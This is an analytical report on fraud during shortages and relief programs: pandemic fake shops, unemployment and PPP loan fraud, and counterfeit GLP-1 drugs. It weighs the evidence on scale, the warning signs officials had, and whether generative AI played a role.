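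These judgments don't establish that the sellers set out to steal, because the main law the FTC enforces doesn't require it to prove intent to deceive. A shortage can produce thousands of complaints about undelivered masks without any new fraudsters entering the market, if real merchants sell stock they only hope to get.

### Shops with nothing to sell

Other sellers never had any stock. Three men in Vietnam registered at least 312 websites, according to the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida in *United States of America v. Thu Phan Dinh*. The sites offered a variety of consumer goods in December 2019, but by March 2020 the men had switched to health and safety products that were running short in the United States. One customer paid for hand sanitizer on March 16 and never received it.

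The men took payments through hundreds of PayPal accounts opened with fake or stolen identities. When buyers complained, the men supplied false tracking numbers that showed a delivery, which dissuaded PayPal from giving refunds. They closed sites that drew too many complaints, moved to other addresses and reopened the old sites later. They gave customers the Irvine Police Department's dispatch number, so the police got the complaint calls. None of the three contested the lawsuit, so the court accepted the government's allegations without a trial.

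The lawsuit alleged tens of thousands of victims. The US embassy in Vietnam put the number at just over 7,000, VOA reported, with total losses of nearly $1 million, or about $140 per victim. By the embassy's figures, buyers lost more than 12 times as much on undelivered orders from Zaappaaz, a real merchant, as they did to this network of over 300 fake shops.

The case is a clear example of existing fraudsters switching to a new theme. They switched within about three months, without generative AI, and could keep using the same methods for payments and fake deliveries. Kemp and colleagues also think existing offenders were more likely than newcomers to be behind the British wave, partly because fraud fell back so soon. The quick fall is weak evidence, since newcomers could have quit when the opportunity passed.

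Another group of fake shops used the Clorox and Lysol names. The FTC sued the operators of 25 of these websites in November 2020, and its *Memorandum in Support of Plaintiff's Motion for Ex Parte Temporary Restraining Order* (2020) describes the scheme. The operators bought search, social media and pop-up ads that led to copies of the brands' own sites. They offered "flash sale" discounts, with free shipping on orders over about $50, and charged buyers immediately. Some buyers never heard from them again, while others got fake delivery information or a worthless item such as a hair tie or a pair of socks.

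The operators sent socks so that, if a buyer disputed the charge, they could show the bank or PayPal that they had shipped something. This sometimes got the buyer's claim rejected at first. Sites often vanished within days or weeks, and new ones took their place. The FTC linked the scheme to more than 50 email addresses and more than 40 PayPal accounts. All the sites gave a street address in Hudson, Ohio, that belonged to the headquarters of the toy company Little Tikes.

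Because these shops offered discounts, they must have profited from the number of people looking for disinfectant rather than from high prices. The FTC traced the scheme back only to July 2020, so as far as anyone knows, the shops weren't part of the spring wave. FTC staff nonetheless mention the case as a response to the surge in April and May. The agency sued "unknown parties", and its case page for *Federal Trade Commission v. One or More Unknown Parties Deceiving Consumers* still doesn't name them and lists the case as pending.

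Generative AI would have helped these operators little with the websites themselves, since the FTC was already describing fake shops as "remarkably polished" in July 2020.

### Complaints with a COVID label

The most widely quoted total for pandemic scams covers much more than undelivered goods. From January 2020 to April 7, 2021, consumers sent in over 436,000 pandemic-related reports and put their fraud losses at $399 million, according to the FTC's *Protecting Consumers During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (2021). The FTC said consumers reported losing about $246 million to all online shopping fraud in 2020, though the two figures cover different periods.

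A report counted as COVID-related if it contained words such as "COVID", "stimulus" or "N95", or if the consumer marked it as related to the pandemic. This definition includes many disputes that have nothing to do with scams on scarce goods. By late March 2020 the FTC (2020) had received more than 7,800 coronavirus-related reports, double the number a week earlier. The first category it listed was travel cancellations and refunds, and an airline's refusal to refund a canceled flight isn't fraud that exploits a surge in demand.

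A year later, travel was still one of the two largest categories of COVID-related fraud reports. The Congressional Research Service's *Tabulating COVID-19-Related Fraud and Financial Loss* (2021) counted 411,661 COVID-related reports by March 28, 2021, of which 226,023 were about fraud. Only 42% of the fraud reports, or about 95,000, mentioned a loss. That is less than a quarter of all COVID-related reports. The rest included reports of identity theft, often from people whose details someone else had used to claim unemployment benefits.

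The label also misses cases, because someone who paid for a puppy and never got it may not have mentioned the virus, even if the seller was exploiting lockdown. The FTC added the option to mark a complaint as COVID-related only after it had begun tracking these reports, which may have made later months look worse than earlier ones. Nobody has published an estimate of either error, so it's impossible to say whether consumers lost more or less than $399 million to pandemic scams.

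### How much warning there was

On February 10, 2020, the FTC warned that scammers were exploiting fear of the coronavirus, including by setting up websites to sell bogus products. About eight weeks later, in the week of April 5, reports of undelivered orders matched the holiday peak and were twice the average rate for 2019. The gap between the warning and the losses was shorter, because buyers usually wait for a parcel before they complain. If they waited two to four weeks, the people who complained that week had ordered between about March 8 and March 28, four to seven weeks after the warning. Other people had presumably lost money earlier.

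The February warning was also vague, covering phishing emails, donations, vaccines and investments but not masks or orders that never arrive. Consumer Action's newsletter *SCAM GRAM* (2020) was more specific that month, describing overpriced face masks that sellers often never delivered. By March 19 the FTC (2020) had published a second alert. It warned about undelivered cleaning, household and medical supplies, as the Northwestern District Attorney's Office's *FTC warns of coronavirus-related scams* shows. Assuming the same waiting times, many people who complained in early April had already paid by then.

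Both February warnings described scams that were already happening, and neither estimated how large the wave would be. A warning about masks alone would have missed most of the complaints that followed. Searching for fake shops could have given earlier notice than waiting for buyers to complain. By April 2020 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre had removed 471 online shops selling fraudulent coronavirus-related items, according to *Products in a Pandemic*.

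Even the complaints could have been useful, because the wave lasted so long. More than 80% of the reports of undelivered orders in April and May came in after the week of April 5. A defender who noticed the rise only that week would have been too late for the first buyers, but could still have warned many who ordered later in April and in May.

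## Pandemic unemployment benefits and business loans

In April 2020, as unemployment reached 14.8%, up from 3.5% in February, the US government began paying out hundreds of billions of dollars to people and businesses that had lost their income. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) estimates that $100 billion or more in unemployment benefits alone was lost to false claims. That is at least 250 times what consumers reported losing to COVID-related fraud, though those reports capture only part of their losses.

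### New money and few questions

States can normally check an unemployment claim with the applicant's former employer. The CARES Act of March 2020 created Pandemic Unemployment Assistance (PUA) for people who often had no such employer, mainly the self-employed and gig workers. According to GAO's *Pandemic Unemployment Assistance*, published in July 2024, applicants in the program's first nine months self-certified their work history and eligibility, and states approved and paid their claims.

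PUA paid $232 a week on average. Until the end of July 2020, people on unemployment benefits also got a federal supplement of $600 a week, according to *Unemployment Insurance*, the head of GAO's testimony to Congress (Dodaro, 2023). That raised the average payment to $832, or 3.6 times as much. States could also backdate claims. Someone who applied at the end of July and claimed to have been out of work since the start of April could collect about 17 weeks of benefits at once, or roughly $14,000. In one case GAO reviewed, a state rejected a claim after about a month because the applicant hadn't completed an identity check. By then, the state had already paid more than $9,000 because the claim was backdated.

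States had received 8 million Pandemic Unemployment Assistance (PUA) applications by the end of May 2020, and many had to process them on very old computer systems. In December 2021, 32 of the 53 states and territories were still running benefit or tax systems from the 1970s and 1980s, according to *Unemployment Insurance Fraud in the Debit Card Market* (Khetan, Leder-Luis and colleagues, 2024).

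The Paycheck Protection Program (PPP) offered small businesses loans that the government would forgive if the borrower spent the money on approved purposes. Banks and other private lenders made the loans, and the Small Business Administration (SBA) guaranteed them in full. Lenders earned a fee on each loan and lost nothing if the borrower committed fraud, provided the lender had acted in good faith. In the program's first 14 days, lenders made about 1.7 million loans worth some $343 billion, according to Kenneth Dieffenbach, who runs the Pandemic Response Accountability Committee, a group of federal inspectors general (*Statement of Kenneth R. Dieffenbach*, 2026). That is about 120,000 loans a day, averaging $200,000 each.

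The SBA also made Economic Injury Disaster Loans of up to $2 million without using private lenders. Applicants could get an advance of $1,000 per employee, up to $10,000, which they did not have to repay.

### What the programs lost

GAO's *Unemployment Insurance* (2023) estimates fraud in unemployment benefits between April 2020 and May 2023 at $100 billion to $135 billion, or 11% to 15% of all benefits paid. The estimate is based partly on 2,540 Pandemic Unemployment Assistance payments that the Labor Department had sampled. The department's inspector general looked for signs of fraud in these payments, and GAO chose 260 for closer review, reading state case files and checking claimants against federal records of deaths, new hires and Social Security numbers. GAO combined its sampling with imputation, which fills in unknown values from known ones, and with an econometric model of claims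 and economic conditions.

The Labor Department, which oversees the state programs, said GAO's model "likely overestimates the level of fraud" and objected to the sampling, according to Government Executive's *Pandemic unemployment fraud as high as $135B, watchdog says* (2023). GAO answered that its 95% confidence interval accounted for the sample's size and design, and that it had used several data sources to account for uncertainty about which payments were fraudulent. In an interview for Federal News Network's *This line of federal improper spending is among the most galling*, GAO called the estimate "likely understated" because its staff lacked a full picture of fraudulent cases to sample from.

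The objection has some merit because the sample was small. If 260 payments were a simple random sample and 20% of them were fraudulent, the 95% margin of error would be about five percentage points. That margin doesn't account for mistakes in deciding whether a suspicious claim was fraudulent.

Khetan and colleagues found a similar rate using a different method. They studied anonymized transactions from about 84,000 debit cards that had received unemployment benefits. They used an algorithm that groups similar cards without being told which are fraudulent, and it picked out those that received unusually large sums and were used mostly for cash withdrawals. In the fastest group, the average time from payment to withdrawal was 14 hours. One card received more than $67,000 over a year, and its holder withdrew $57,000 of that in cash.

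These suspicious cards received 11.3% of the benefits, close to the bottom of GAO's range. Some may have belonged to honest people who preferred cash or shared a card with relatives. However, the cards were more common in metropolitan areas with more reports of identity theft, as one would expect if many were fraudulent.

Earlier estimates were lower largely because they left out PUA or assumed that its fraud rate was no higher than that of regular benefits. GAO's previous estimate, from December 2022, was at least $60 billion, based on applying the fraud rate in regular benefits to all the programs. RealClearPolicy's *Up To $135 Billion In Pandemic Unemployment Fraud* (2023) uses the newer estimate to calculate that the fraud rate in PUA was between 15% and 26% if all the additional fraud was in that program. That range is consistent with the 20% that the Labor Department's inspector general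 found in an audit of four large states.

By May 2023, states had identified $5.3 billion in fraudulent payments and recovered $1.2 billion, about one cent for every dollar that GAO estimates fraudsters took. Route Fifty's *Pandemic unemployment insurance fraud could have cost $135B, says government watchdog* (2023) explains that states had little reason to try harder because they paid for the staff time while the recovered money went to the federal government.

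The SBA's inspector general identified $136 billion in potentially fraudulent disaster loans, or 33% of the money disbursed, and $64 billion in potentially fraudulent PPP loans, or 8%. *Is Fraud Contagious?* (Griffin, Kruger and Mahajan 2024) points out that the inspector general had less data on PPP. For example, loans flagged for suspicious internet addresses made up $55.7 billion of the disaster loan total, but address data weren't available for PPP. Without that flag, the disaster loan figure would still be at least $80 billion, about a fifth of the money, so disaster loans probably had the higher fraud rate.

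Many fraudsters used other people's names. Khetan and colleagues cite a 2,920% increase from 2019 to 2020 in reports to the FTC of identity theft involving government documents or benefits. The FTC's totals for that whole category rose seventeenfold, an increase of only about 1,650%, so the larger figure probably covers only benefits, not documents such as passports.

### Comparing payouts and checks

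Congress raised the payout and weakened the checks on applicants in the same law, so we can't tell from the total losses which change mattered more. Comparing cases with similar payouts but different checks is more informative.

PUA and regular unemployment benefits came with the same $600 supplement, but PUA had weaker verification. In the four states where Khetan and colleagues could tell the payments apart, 20% of PUA money went to suspicious cards, compared with 13.3% for the other programs. Some of the gap may come from their method, which first sorts cards by how much they received, so large backdated payments could make honest PUA recipients look suspicious.

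Between September 2020 and June 2021, 23 of the 41 states in the study started verifying applicants' identities, each at a different time, typically by asking for photos of the applicant and an ID. Khetan and colleagues compared payments in the six months before and after each state's change, using the other states to account for national trends such as changes in the supplement. Payments to suspicious cards fell by 27%, while payments to ordinary cards didn't change significantly.

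This is good evidence that checks reduce fraud, but the 27% may overstate the national effect. State officials told U.S. Digital Response's *Validate Identity* project that criminals moved on when a state tightened its checks. If some went to states without verification, the comparison counts fraud that moved as fraud prevented.

The effect might also have been larger if states had checked everyone, but some verified only new applicants and kept paying people they had already approved. GAO describes a July 2020 claim in a state that began verifying identities a month later. The state paid more than $13,000 on the claim over 65 weeks, despite an unusually high number of claims from the same single-family address.

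Most states added these checks late. GAO asked officials in 2023 when their states had used each check in PUA, and got answers from 47 states and the District of Columbia:

| Check | April 2020 | June 2020 | Peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government-issued ID | 35% | 58% | 85% |
| Identity verification by an outside company | 19% | 29% | 79% |
| Search for claims in several states (Integrity Data Hub) | 48% | 63% | 83% |
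| Applicant's internet address | 48% | 69% | 88% |
| Data analytics | 44% | 58% | 92% |

GAO didn't verify the answers or establish whether a state used a check on every claim, so actual coverage may have been lower. Only a quarter of the states were using outside identity verification in May 2020, and 8 million people had applied by the end of that month.

Business loans offer a more direct test, because some borrowers could choose between a larger payout and a weaker check. In 2021, a business that wanted a second PPP loan of more than $150,000 had to submit documents, such as bank statements or tax returns, proving that its revenue had fallen by at least 25%. Borrowers seeking smaller loans had to meet the same condition but didn't have to prove it up front.

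Aman-Rana, Gingerich and Sukhtankar (2023), in *Screen Now, Save Later?*, found that many borrowers responded by asking for $150,000 or slightly less, a cluster that had not appeared in 2020. Firms whose first loans had irregularities, such as exceeding the permitted amount, were the most likely to do this, giving up part of the payout to avoid the check. The researchers estimate that the rule reduced overpayments by $3,551 per affected firm, or $744 million in total. That total is small relative to the program, but the rule affected only 209,482 firms, and lenders made 11.5 million PPP loans in all.

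### Lenders with different standards

All lenders took applications for the same federal program, but some checked them more carefully than others. Griffin, Kruger and Mahajan (2023), in *Did FinTech Lenders Facilitate PPP Fraud?*, looked for loans to unregistered businesses, several loans at one home address, implausibly high pay per employee, and job numbers that conflicted with those on the same borrower's application for a disaster loan advance. None of these signs proves fraud, but together they flagged 1.41 million loans worth $64.2 billion.

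According to *Testimony by Professor John M. Griffin* (Griffin, 2022), the 12 lenders with the highest rates were all fintechs, companies that lend mainly online. Ten large ones had rates above 25%. The difference remained after the researchers controlled for the type of borrower and loan. Online lending itself wasn't the problem, since Square and Intuit also lend online and were among the lenders with the lowest rates. Both already had many business customers and a reputation to lose.

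One lender, Capital Plus, objected that the original data included loans it had never made, according to Financial Advisor's *Fintechs Found To Be Much More Likely To OK Suspicious PPP Loans*. The lender said it had turned down more than 20% of the loans that the SBA listed as approved or funded. The later study by Griffin and colleagues used data from January 2022 that excluded canceled loans, and suspicious loans were still concentrated among fintechs.

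The change over time also suggests that speed alone did not cause the fraud. In April 2020, when the money went out fastest, the rate of suspicious loans in the median county was 6.9% for fintechs and 6.1% for traditional lenders. By May 2021, the final month, it was 28.7% for fintechs and 10.0% for traditional lenders. Fintechs' share of loans also grew, from less than 5% in the first round to more than 80% in the final month.

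Fraudsters probably sought out the lenders with the weakest checks, so a lender's high fraud rate reflects who applied as well as how many false applications it approved. A defender could still use the rate to predict where fraud would be worst. But some of the fraudsters would presumably have gone elsewhere if that lender had tightened its checks.

### When the payout changed

Changes in the unemployment supplement provide a rough test of whether the size of the payout affected fraud. The supplement was $600 a week until the end of July 2020, then $300 for up to six weeks. It lapsed in the fall and returned at $300 in late December, when Congress also began requiring PUA applicants to document their past work.

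Griffin and colleagues found that counties with more suspicious PPP loans also had more new unemployment claims in 2020, without having lost more jobs. A county one standard deviation above the average in suspicious loans had 4.3 extra claims per 100 workers from March to December, about a tenth of the average number of claims. The excess peaked in April but lasted until around November, long after the $600 supplement had ended, and did not return when the supplement resumed.

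This is weak evidence that verification mattered more than the payout. Someone who applied in October could still backdate a claim to the spring and presumably collect the $600 for those weeks. The excess also seems to have faded before the new document rule took effect. It began in March, before the new programs were paying benefits, so some of it may not have been fraud.

Applicants clearly considered the payout when deciding what to claim. Some PPP borrowers had received a disaster loan advance that implied at least three more employees than they reported to PPP. Of these borrowers, 43% claimed ten or more employees for the advance, which earned them the maximum, but only one for PPP. Griffin also found 938 loans of $20,000 each for "miscellaneous crop farming" in downtown Chicago.

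Checks on applicants therefore look like the better guide to where fraud was worst during the pandemic. But all the programs compared were generous, and weak checks were nothing new. In 2019, states overpaid an average of 9% of unemployment benefits, and some as much as 32%, without losing anything like $100 billion to fraud. The large payout and the surge in applications are much better explanations for why the wave came in 2020.

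### Copying a fraud that worked

Suspicious loans made up 31.7% of PPP loans in Cook County, which includes Chicago, but 8.8% in New York County and 6.1% in Los Angeles County. Differences in payouts and fraud checks can't easily explain this gap, because businesses in all three counties could use the same online lenders under the same federal rules.

Griffin and colleagues argue that people learned about PPP fraud from their friends. Among zip codes with the same rate of suspicious loans in the first round of PPP, the rate then grew much faster in those with strong Facebook ties to places where such loans were common, even distant ones. Physical distance made no difference once the researchers accounted for these ties. They also matched more than 17,600 members of 136 social media groups about pandemic relief to PPP loans. Members of groups that used words such as "sauce" and "method", slang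 for instructions on getting the money, had higher rates of suspicious loans than members of more ordinary groups.

Friends tend to resemble each other, which could produce the same pattern even if they learned nothing from one another. However, controlling for income, education and other local characteristics made little difference, and people in connected places also tended to choose the same fintech lenders, which is harder to explain by resemblance alone. In the entry model, a friend's free instructions lower the skill needed to start. This also makes a wave harder to forecast, because two places with the same rules and payout can have very different amounts of fraud.

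Darling and Singh, writing for the Niskanen Center, a think tank, blame international criminal gangs for most of the unemployment fraud. If they're right, it was more organized than much of the PPP fraud. Some PPP borrowers weren't career criminals. About 25% of the investment advisers who received early PPP loans listed more employees on their applications than in their regulatory filings, according to ABA Journal's *The Big Bilk*.

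Most of these people were unlikely to be charged. By July 2022, prosecutors had brought charges over fewer than one in 10,000 of the loans that Griffin's team had flagged. At those odds, even a punishment that a fraudster would pay $1 million to avoid lowers the expected value of a false $20,000 loan by only about $100. The true odds will be higher, because Congress has given prosecutors until 2030 to bring cases over PPP and disaster loans. But investigators were overwhelmed. By January 2023, the Labor Department's inspector general had opened more than 198,000 unemployment cases and complaints, which had led to about 1,240 indictments or initial charges. This is much closer to a situation where the number of investigators stays fixed as the number of fraudsters grows than to one where more fraudsters make fraud riskier.

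### What officials could see at the time

Officials had warnings throughout 2020, and some came early enough to protect a large part of the money:

- Before the pandemic: in 2015, the Labor Department's inspector general had recommended extra checks on claims from anonymous internet addresses and a search for multiple claims from the same address. The recommendations were still open in July 2024.
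- Spring 2020: the SBA's inspector general, Mike Ware, raised the risk of fraud with officials who were deciding how to pay out the money quickly, but told ABC News that they hadn't heeded his warnings. PPP lent its $343 billion in 14 days that April.
- The early months of the pandemic: complaints to Ware's hotline rose from fewer than 1,000 a year to 6,000 a week, Dieffenbach told Congress.
- July 2020: officials in one state noticed a surge in suspected fraudulent PUA claims and brought in a new identity verification service. The $600 supplement ended the same month.
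- August 2020: Cross River, a bank, ended its partnership with the fintech Kabbage, partly because of concerns about how Kabbage reviewed applications, according to *How Fintechs Facilitated Fraud in the Paycheck Protection Program* (2022), a House subcommittee report. PPP's first phase closed that month.
- Fall 2020: an internal SBA analysis found more than 2 million PPP loans, worth $189 billion, that might have broken the rules, according to POGO's *Red Flags*. In October, the Labor Department's inspector general reported that PUA's rules put it at high risk of fraud.

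The hotline is the most striking of these signals, since one week brought in more complaints than six normal years. The surge came too late for much of the first round, because PPP had lent 43% of its eventual $793 billion within two weeks. Dieffenbach doesn't date the surge more precisely, and the number of complaints doesn't show how many were about real fraud. The inspector general's office later needed a risk model to decide which complaints to pursue.

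But PPP had lent only $525 billion when the first phase ended, which left about $268 billion for 2021. By the time lending resumed in January, officials had seen the hotline surge, the SBA's own analysis, and a report from Ware that identified tens of billions of dollars in potentially fraudulent disaster loans. The SBA replied that many of the loans he flagged were legitimate, according to Arizent's *An avalanche of fraud buried a small-business relief program*. Even if the SBA was right, the warnings came months before PPP's worst period. The new document rule covered only second loans above $150,000, and the share of suspicious loans at fintechs kept rising until May.

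PUA ran until September 2021, although 20 states ended it that June or July, so a fraud check introduced in summer 2020 could still have protected a year of payments. Khetan and colleagues estimate that identity verification in every state from March 2020 would have saved about $9 billion, including $1.8 billion that states did save by adopting it later. Their figures exclude the federal supplements, so the savings could have been larger.

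### Fraud without generative AI

The people who defrauded these programs had no generative AI and little need for it. One person used stolen identities to file about 250 Pandemic Unemployment Assistance claims in several states and later had to repay $1.6 million, or roughly $6,400 per claim. Even if each form had taken an hour to type, the labor would have been worth far less than that. GAO's sample included an email address associated with more than 2,000 other payments.

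Some forgeries were crude. GAO found that one state had accepted a tax form with several different fonts and Social Security numbers that didn't match the applicant's. According to POGO, prosecutors alleged falsified payroll documents in at least 107 PPP cases from the first year. Krebs on Security (2021) shows a failed attempt in which an applicant wore a Halloween mask to a video call with ID.me, the company that verified identities for many states.

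Better fake images could have helped the man in the mask, but they would have made little difference to a PUA claim in the summer of 2020, when applicants often didn't have to prove what they said. They matter more when a program requires a photo of the applicant's face or a bank statement. The 27% reduction from identity verification and the savings from PPP's document rule both date from before cheap image generators, so the same checks may be less effective now.

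## The shortage of weight-loss drugs

The shortage of GLP-1 drugs, which treat diabetes and obesity, lasted almost three years and overlapped with the spread of generative AI. Unlike the mask shortage, it had official start and end dates. If scarcity was what attracted fraudsters, they should have lost interest once supply recovered.

GLP-1 drugs imitate a hormone that helps control blood sugar and reduces appetite. Novo Nordisk sells one of them, semaglutide, as Ozempic for type 2 diabetes and as Wegovy for weight loss. Eli Lilly sells tirzepatide, which also imitates a second hormone, as Mounjaro for type 2 diabetes and as Zepbound for weight loss. All four products were injections during the shortage, though Novo Nordisk now also sells Wegovy as a pill.

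Doctors can prescribe Ozempic (semaglutide) for weight loss even though the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has approved it only for people with diabetes. New customers drawn by celebrity endorsements and news coverage therefore competed with people with diabetes for the same supply. Ashraf, Mackey and colleagues (2024), in *Multifactor Quality and Safety Analysis of Semaglutide Products Sold by Online Sellers*, blame the shortages on this demand combined with limited capacity at several factories. The number of semaglutide prescriptions filled by pharmacies rose by 442%, according to Ferruggia (2025), in *FDA Ends Semaglutide Shortage Listing, Contributing to Ongoing Legal Challenges*.

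The FDA put Wegovy on its shortage list on March 31, 2022, and Ozempic on August 23 of that year, according to its *Declaratory Order* (2025), which declared both shortages over on February 21, 2025. According to its *Declaratory Order* (2024), the agency also listed two tirzepatide drugs, Mounjaro on December 15, 2022, and Zepbound in April 2024, and removed both on October 2, 2024. Pharmacies that made their own versions sued five days later. The FDA reconsidered, and on December 19 it again concluded that the shortage was over.

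The FDA's shortage list only covers national supply. By law, a drug is in shortage when demand or projected demand in the United States exceeds supply, so it can leave the list while some pharmacies are still out of stock. In February 2025, the FDA acknowledged that some patients were having trouble filling semaglutide prescriptions but attributed this to distribution. The list also doesn't account for price. Ozempic cost nearly $1,000 a month without insurance in June 2024, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Scams tied to Ozempic and other new weight-loss drugs are surging*. The recovery in supply didn't help people who couldn't pay that much.

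### Fraudulent sellers and disputed ones

People who couldn't get the drug from an ordinary pharmacy had several alternatives, and some were legal:

- Illegal online pharmacies sell prescription drugs without a valid license or without asking for a prescription. Some ship a working drug.
- Counterfeiters copy the packaging of a brand such as Ozempic and put something else inside, or the wrong amount of the drug.
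- Nondelivery scammers take the money and ship nothing.
- Compounding pharmacies mix drugs themselves, normally for patients whose needs no approved product meets. The FDA doesn't review these versions for safety or quality.

Compounding pharmacies generally can't make copies of an approved drug in large amounts, but most of that restriction doesn't apply while the drug is on the FDA's shortage list. When the shortages of tirzepatide and semaglutide ended, the agency gave pharmacies a grace period to stop making copies. According to an FDA timeline (2026), that period ended in March 2025 for tirzepatide and in April or May for semaglutide, depending on the type of pharmacy.

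Some compounders kept selling the drugs by adding an ingredient such as vitamin B12 and presenting the mixture as tailored medicine. In April 2026 the FDA said it might treat such a mixture as a copy if the amounts were within 10% of the approved strengths and patients took it the same way. It also said it didn't intend to act against a compounder that filled four or fewer prescriptions for a copy in a month. The agency has sent 88 letters since September 2025 about misleading claims for compounded versions, according to *Safety risks in the GLP-1 market* (2026), a report by the advocacy group Partnership for Safe Medicines.

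Not all of these products should be counted as fraud. A patient may have paid for a drug that was weaker or riskier than the ad suggested, but a real pharmacy usually made it, and regulators can find that pharmacy. Outright fraud also occurs in the same market. The FDA (2025) describes compounded drugs whose labels name a pharmacy that doesn't exist or a licensed pharmacy that didn't make them.

Reports of side effects don't separate these cases either. By July 31, 2025, the FDA had received 605 reports about compounded semaglutide and 545 about compounded tirzepatide. Many described side effects that the approved drugs also have, and most compounding pharmacies don't have to report problems.

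### Six orders for semaglutide

The best evidence about what illegal sellers delivered comes from test purchases by Ashraf and colleagues. In July 2023, when Ozempic and Wegovy were both on the shortage list, they searched Google and Bing for phrases such as "buy Ozempic without prescription". They collected 1,080 links, of which 317 went to online pharmacies. Of these pharmacy links, 134 (42%) led to illegal sellers, on 59 different websites.

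The 30 busiest sites connected to this trade had an estimated 4.7 million visits from July to September 2023. That number overstates interest in illegal semaglutide because it counts all visitors, and many of the sites also sold other drugs. About 13% of the visits went to Empower, a compounding pharmacy that still had a California license in November 2025, when the state's pharmacy board petitioned to revoke it. Even specialists have trouble distinguishing illegal sellers from disputed ones.

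The researchers then ordered from six sellers that appeared often in the search results, asked for no prescription and charged low prices. The three offering vials of unbranded semaglutide powder all delivered, but none of the three offering Ozempic pens did.

The vials contained 29–39% more semaglutide than the label stated, so a buyer who followed the label would have taken an overdose. Measured purity was 8–14%, although the sellers advertised 99%. All three samples also contained endotoxin, a residue of bacteria, but no live microbes.

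The pen sellers sent tracking numbers for fake courier companies, whose websites showed the parcels stuck at customs. The sellers then demanded fees of $1,200, €450 (about $480) and $650 to release the parcels. Hungarian customs confirmed that the parcels didn't exist. The orders had cost between $220 and $410 with shipping, so every fee was higher than the most expensive order. The sellers used the advertised price mainly to find people who might pay a second time.

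The brand in short supply at pharmacies was the one that never arrived, but six orders are too few to establish how common nondelivery was. Even if the researchers had chosen the sellers at random, three failures out of six would be consistent with a true rate anywhere from 12% to 88%. They also bought everything during the shortage, so there is no earlier or later sample for comparison.

In a shorter report on the same purchases, *Safety and Risk Assessment of No-Prescription Online Semaglutide Purchases*, Ashraf, Mackey and colleagues (2024) note that the FDA sent warning letters to two of the six sellers, both of which had delivered. As with masks, the authorities could more easily reach businesses that shipped something.

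Many of the sellers were probably not new to crime. Illegal online pharmacies often belong to large networks, according to *Injectable Weight Loss Drugs Illegally Sold Online Pose Danger to Patients* (2024), from NABP, the association of US pharmacy boards. One of the pen sellers in the test offered semaglutide alongside ivermectin and ephedrine. The three pen sellers' confirmation emails were nearly identical and came from the same free online shop software, which had made fake pharmacies cheap to set up without AI.

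### A security vendor's count

The most widely quoted number comes from McAfee, which sells security software. In *How Ozempic Scams Put People's Finances and Health at Risk*, the company reported that phishing attempts related to Ozempic, Wegovy and semaglutide were 183% higher in the first four months of 2024 than in October to December 2023. It counted 176,871 phishing attempts and 449 risky web addresses, and found 207 scam listings for Ozempic on one day in April.

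McAfee compares a four-month period with a three-month one. If it compared totals, the monthly rate still more than doubled, rising by about 112%. McAfee doesn't explain how it counted the attempts, and it has a commercial interest in large numbers. The later period also includes January, when many people resolve to lose weight.

Semaglutide was on the shortage list throughout both periods, so the start of the shortage can't explain the rise. A worsening of the shortage over the winter could explain it, but so could growing interest in the drugs.

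### After supply recovered

Official warnings continued after the shortages ended. Three weeks after the FDA took semaglutide off its shortage list, the FBI warned that some products sold as compounded semaglutide contained none of the drug, according to ABC News' *FBI issues safety warning about counterfeit versions of weight loss drug semaglutide* (2025). In August 2025 the FDA alerted state pharmacy boards to reports of fraudulent compounded GLP-1 drugs, according to the Kentucky Board of Pharmacy's *Public Service Alert* (2025). The Partnership for Safe Medicines reports that the FDA warned consumers about counterfeit Ozempic in December 2023 and again in December 2025.

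The Better Business Bureau (BBB), a nonprofit that collects consumer complaints, also saw a sharp increase in late 2025 in reports about supplements that supposedly worked like GLP-1 drugs, according to *Weight-Loss Scams Are Everywhere, and AI Is Making Them Harder to Spot* (Collier, 2026). Collier gives no figure. Because the reports were about supplements, the increase is weak evidence about sales of fake Ozempic.

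The Wisconsin Better Business Bureau's *Scam alert* shows how broad the category is. Of the ten cases it describes, four involved supplements or patches. One buyer paid more than $70 for patches that supposedly contained GLP-1 but turned out to be collagen. Another paid an online pharmacy over $750 for a drug and then stopped getting replies. In a third case, a courier took a $279 order to the wrong address, which may have been just bad service.

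| Date | Supply and price | Fraud and warnings |
|---|---|---|
| March–December 2022 | FDA lists Wegovy, Ozempic and Mounjaro as in shortage | No figures |
| July–September 2023 | Shortages continue | Web searches lead to 59 illegal sellers |
| December 2023 | Shortages continue | FDA warns of counterfeit Ozempic |
| January–April 2024 | FDA adds Zepbound to the list in April | McAfee's phishing count is 183% higher than in late 2023 |
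| June 2024 | Ozempic costs nearly $1,000 a month without insurance | Scams continue |
| October–December 2024 | Tirzepatide shortage ends; Novo Nordisk reports that all semaglutide injections are available | No figures |
| February–March 2025 | Semaglutide shortage ends; grace period for tirzepatide copies expires | FBI warns of fraudulent semaglutide |
| April–May 2025 | Grace periods for semaglutide copies expire | No figures |
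| August 2025 | Neither drug in shortage | FDA alerts pharmacy boards to fraudulent compounded drugs |
| Late 2025 | Neither drug in shortage | BBB reports a surge about supplements; FDA warns again of counterfeit Ozempic |

The entries in the right-hand column don't form a trend, because each records something different and comes from a different organization. The lack of figures for 2022 may only mean that nobody had started counting. The website traffic figures cover a single quarter, so they can't show whether public interest rose and fell with the shortage. The table does show that fraud persisted for at least ten months after the last of these shortages ended.

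### Borrowed faces

Many newer ads feature celebrities and doctors. In one case from the Wisconsin Better Business Bureau, a buyer saw what looked like Oprah Winfrey and a doctor recommending a supplement called Lipo Max as a safer alternative to injections. The buyer spent over $300 on it and later suspected that AI had generated the video. Another buyer watched a 30-minute presentation that appeared to feature Mark Hyman, a real doctor, and received a plant extract the video had never mentioned. Hyman's official website showed no connection to the product.

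These complaints are decent evidence of false endorsements, but weaker evidence of AI use. The first buyer only suspected AI. The second complaint doesn't mention it, and a scammer could have edited real footage. In ConsumerAffairs' *No, Oprah isn't selling a GLP-1*, a researcher at the security company Avast does describe AI-generated videos that closely imitate Winfrey's voice and expressions, but the article doesn't explain how Avast identified them.

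Check Point, another security company, published examples of ads from Britain, Spain, France, Italy and Germany. A British ad used National Health Service branding and told the story of "Daisy", a 41-year-old nurse from Leeds who had lost weight along with her partner. A brand called HHVB appeared in France with French flags and a "made in France" label, and in Germany with a German flag and a claim that it was made there. Spanish and French ads used the names or logos of the national medicines agencies.

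The reused brand and misused logos are visible in the ads. Check Point also identifies visual glitches typical of generated video in a clip of two people in scrubs spraying something into their mouths. However, it describes no systematic method for separating AI images from edited stock photos and doesn't count the ads. Its claim that AI lets criminals work at a scale that was impossible a year earlier is therefore plausible but unproven. The same is true of its claims about generated shops and reviews. One Spanish ad displayed a count of more than 123,000 ratings, but the scammers could have invented that number without generating any reviews.

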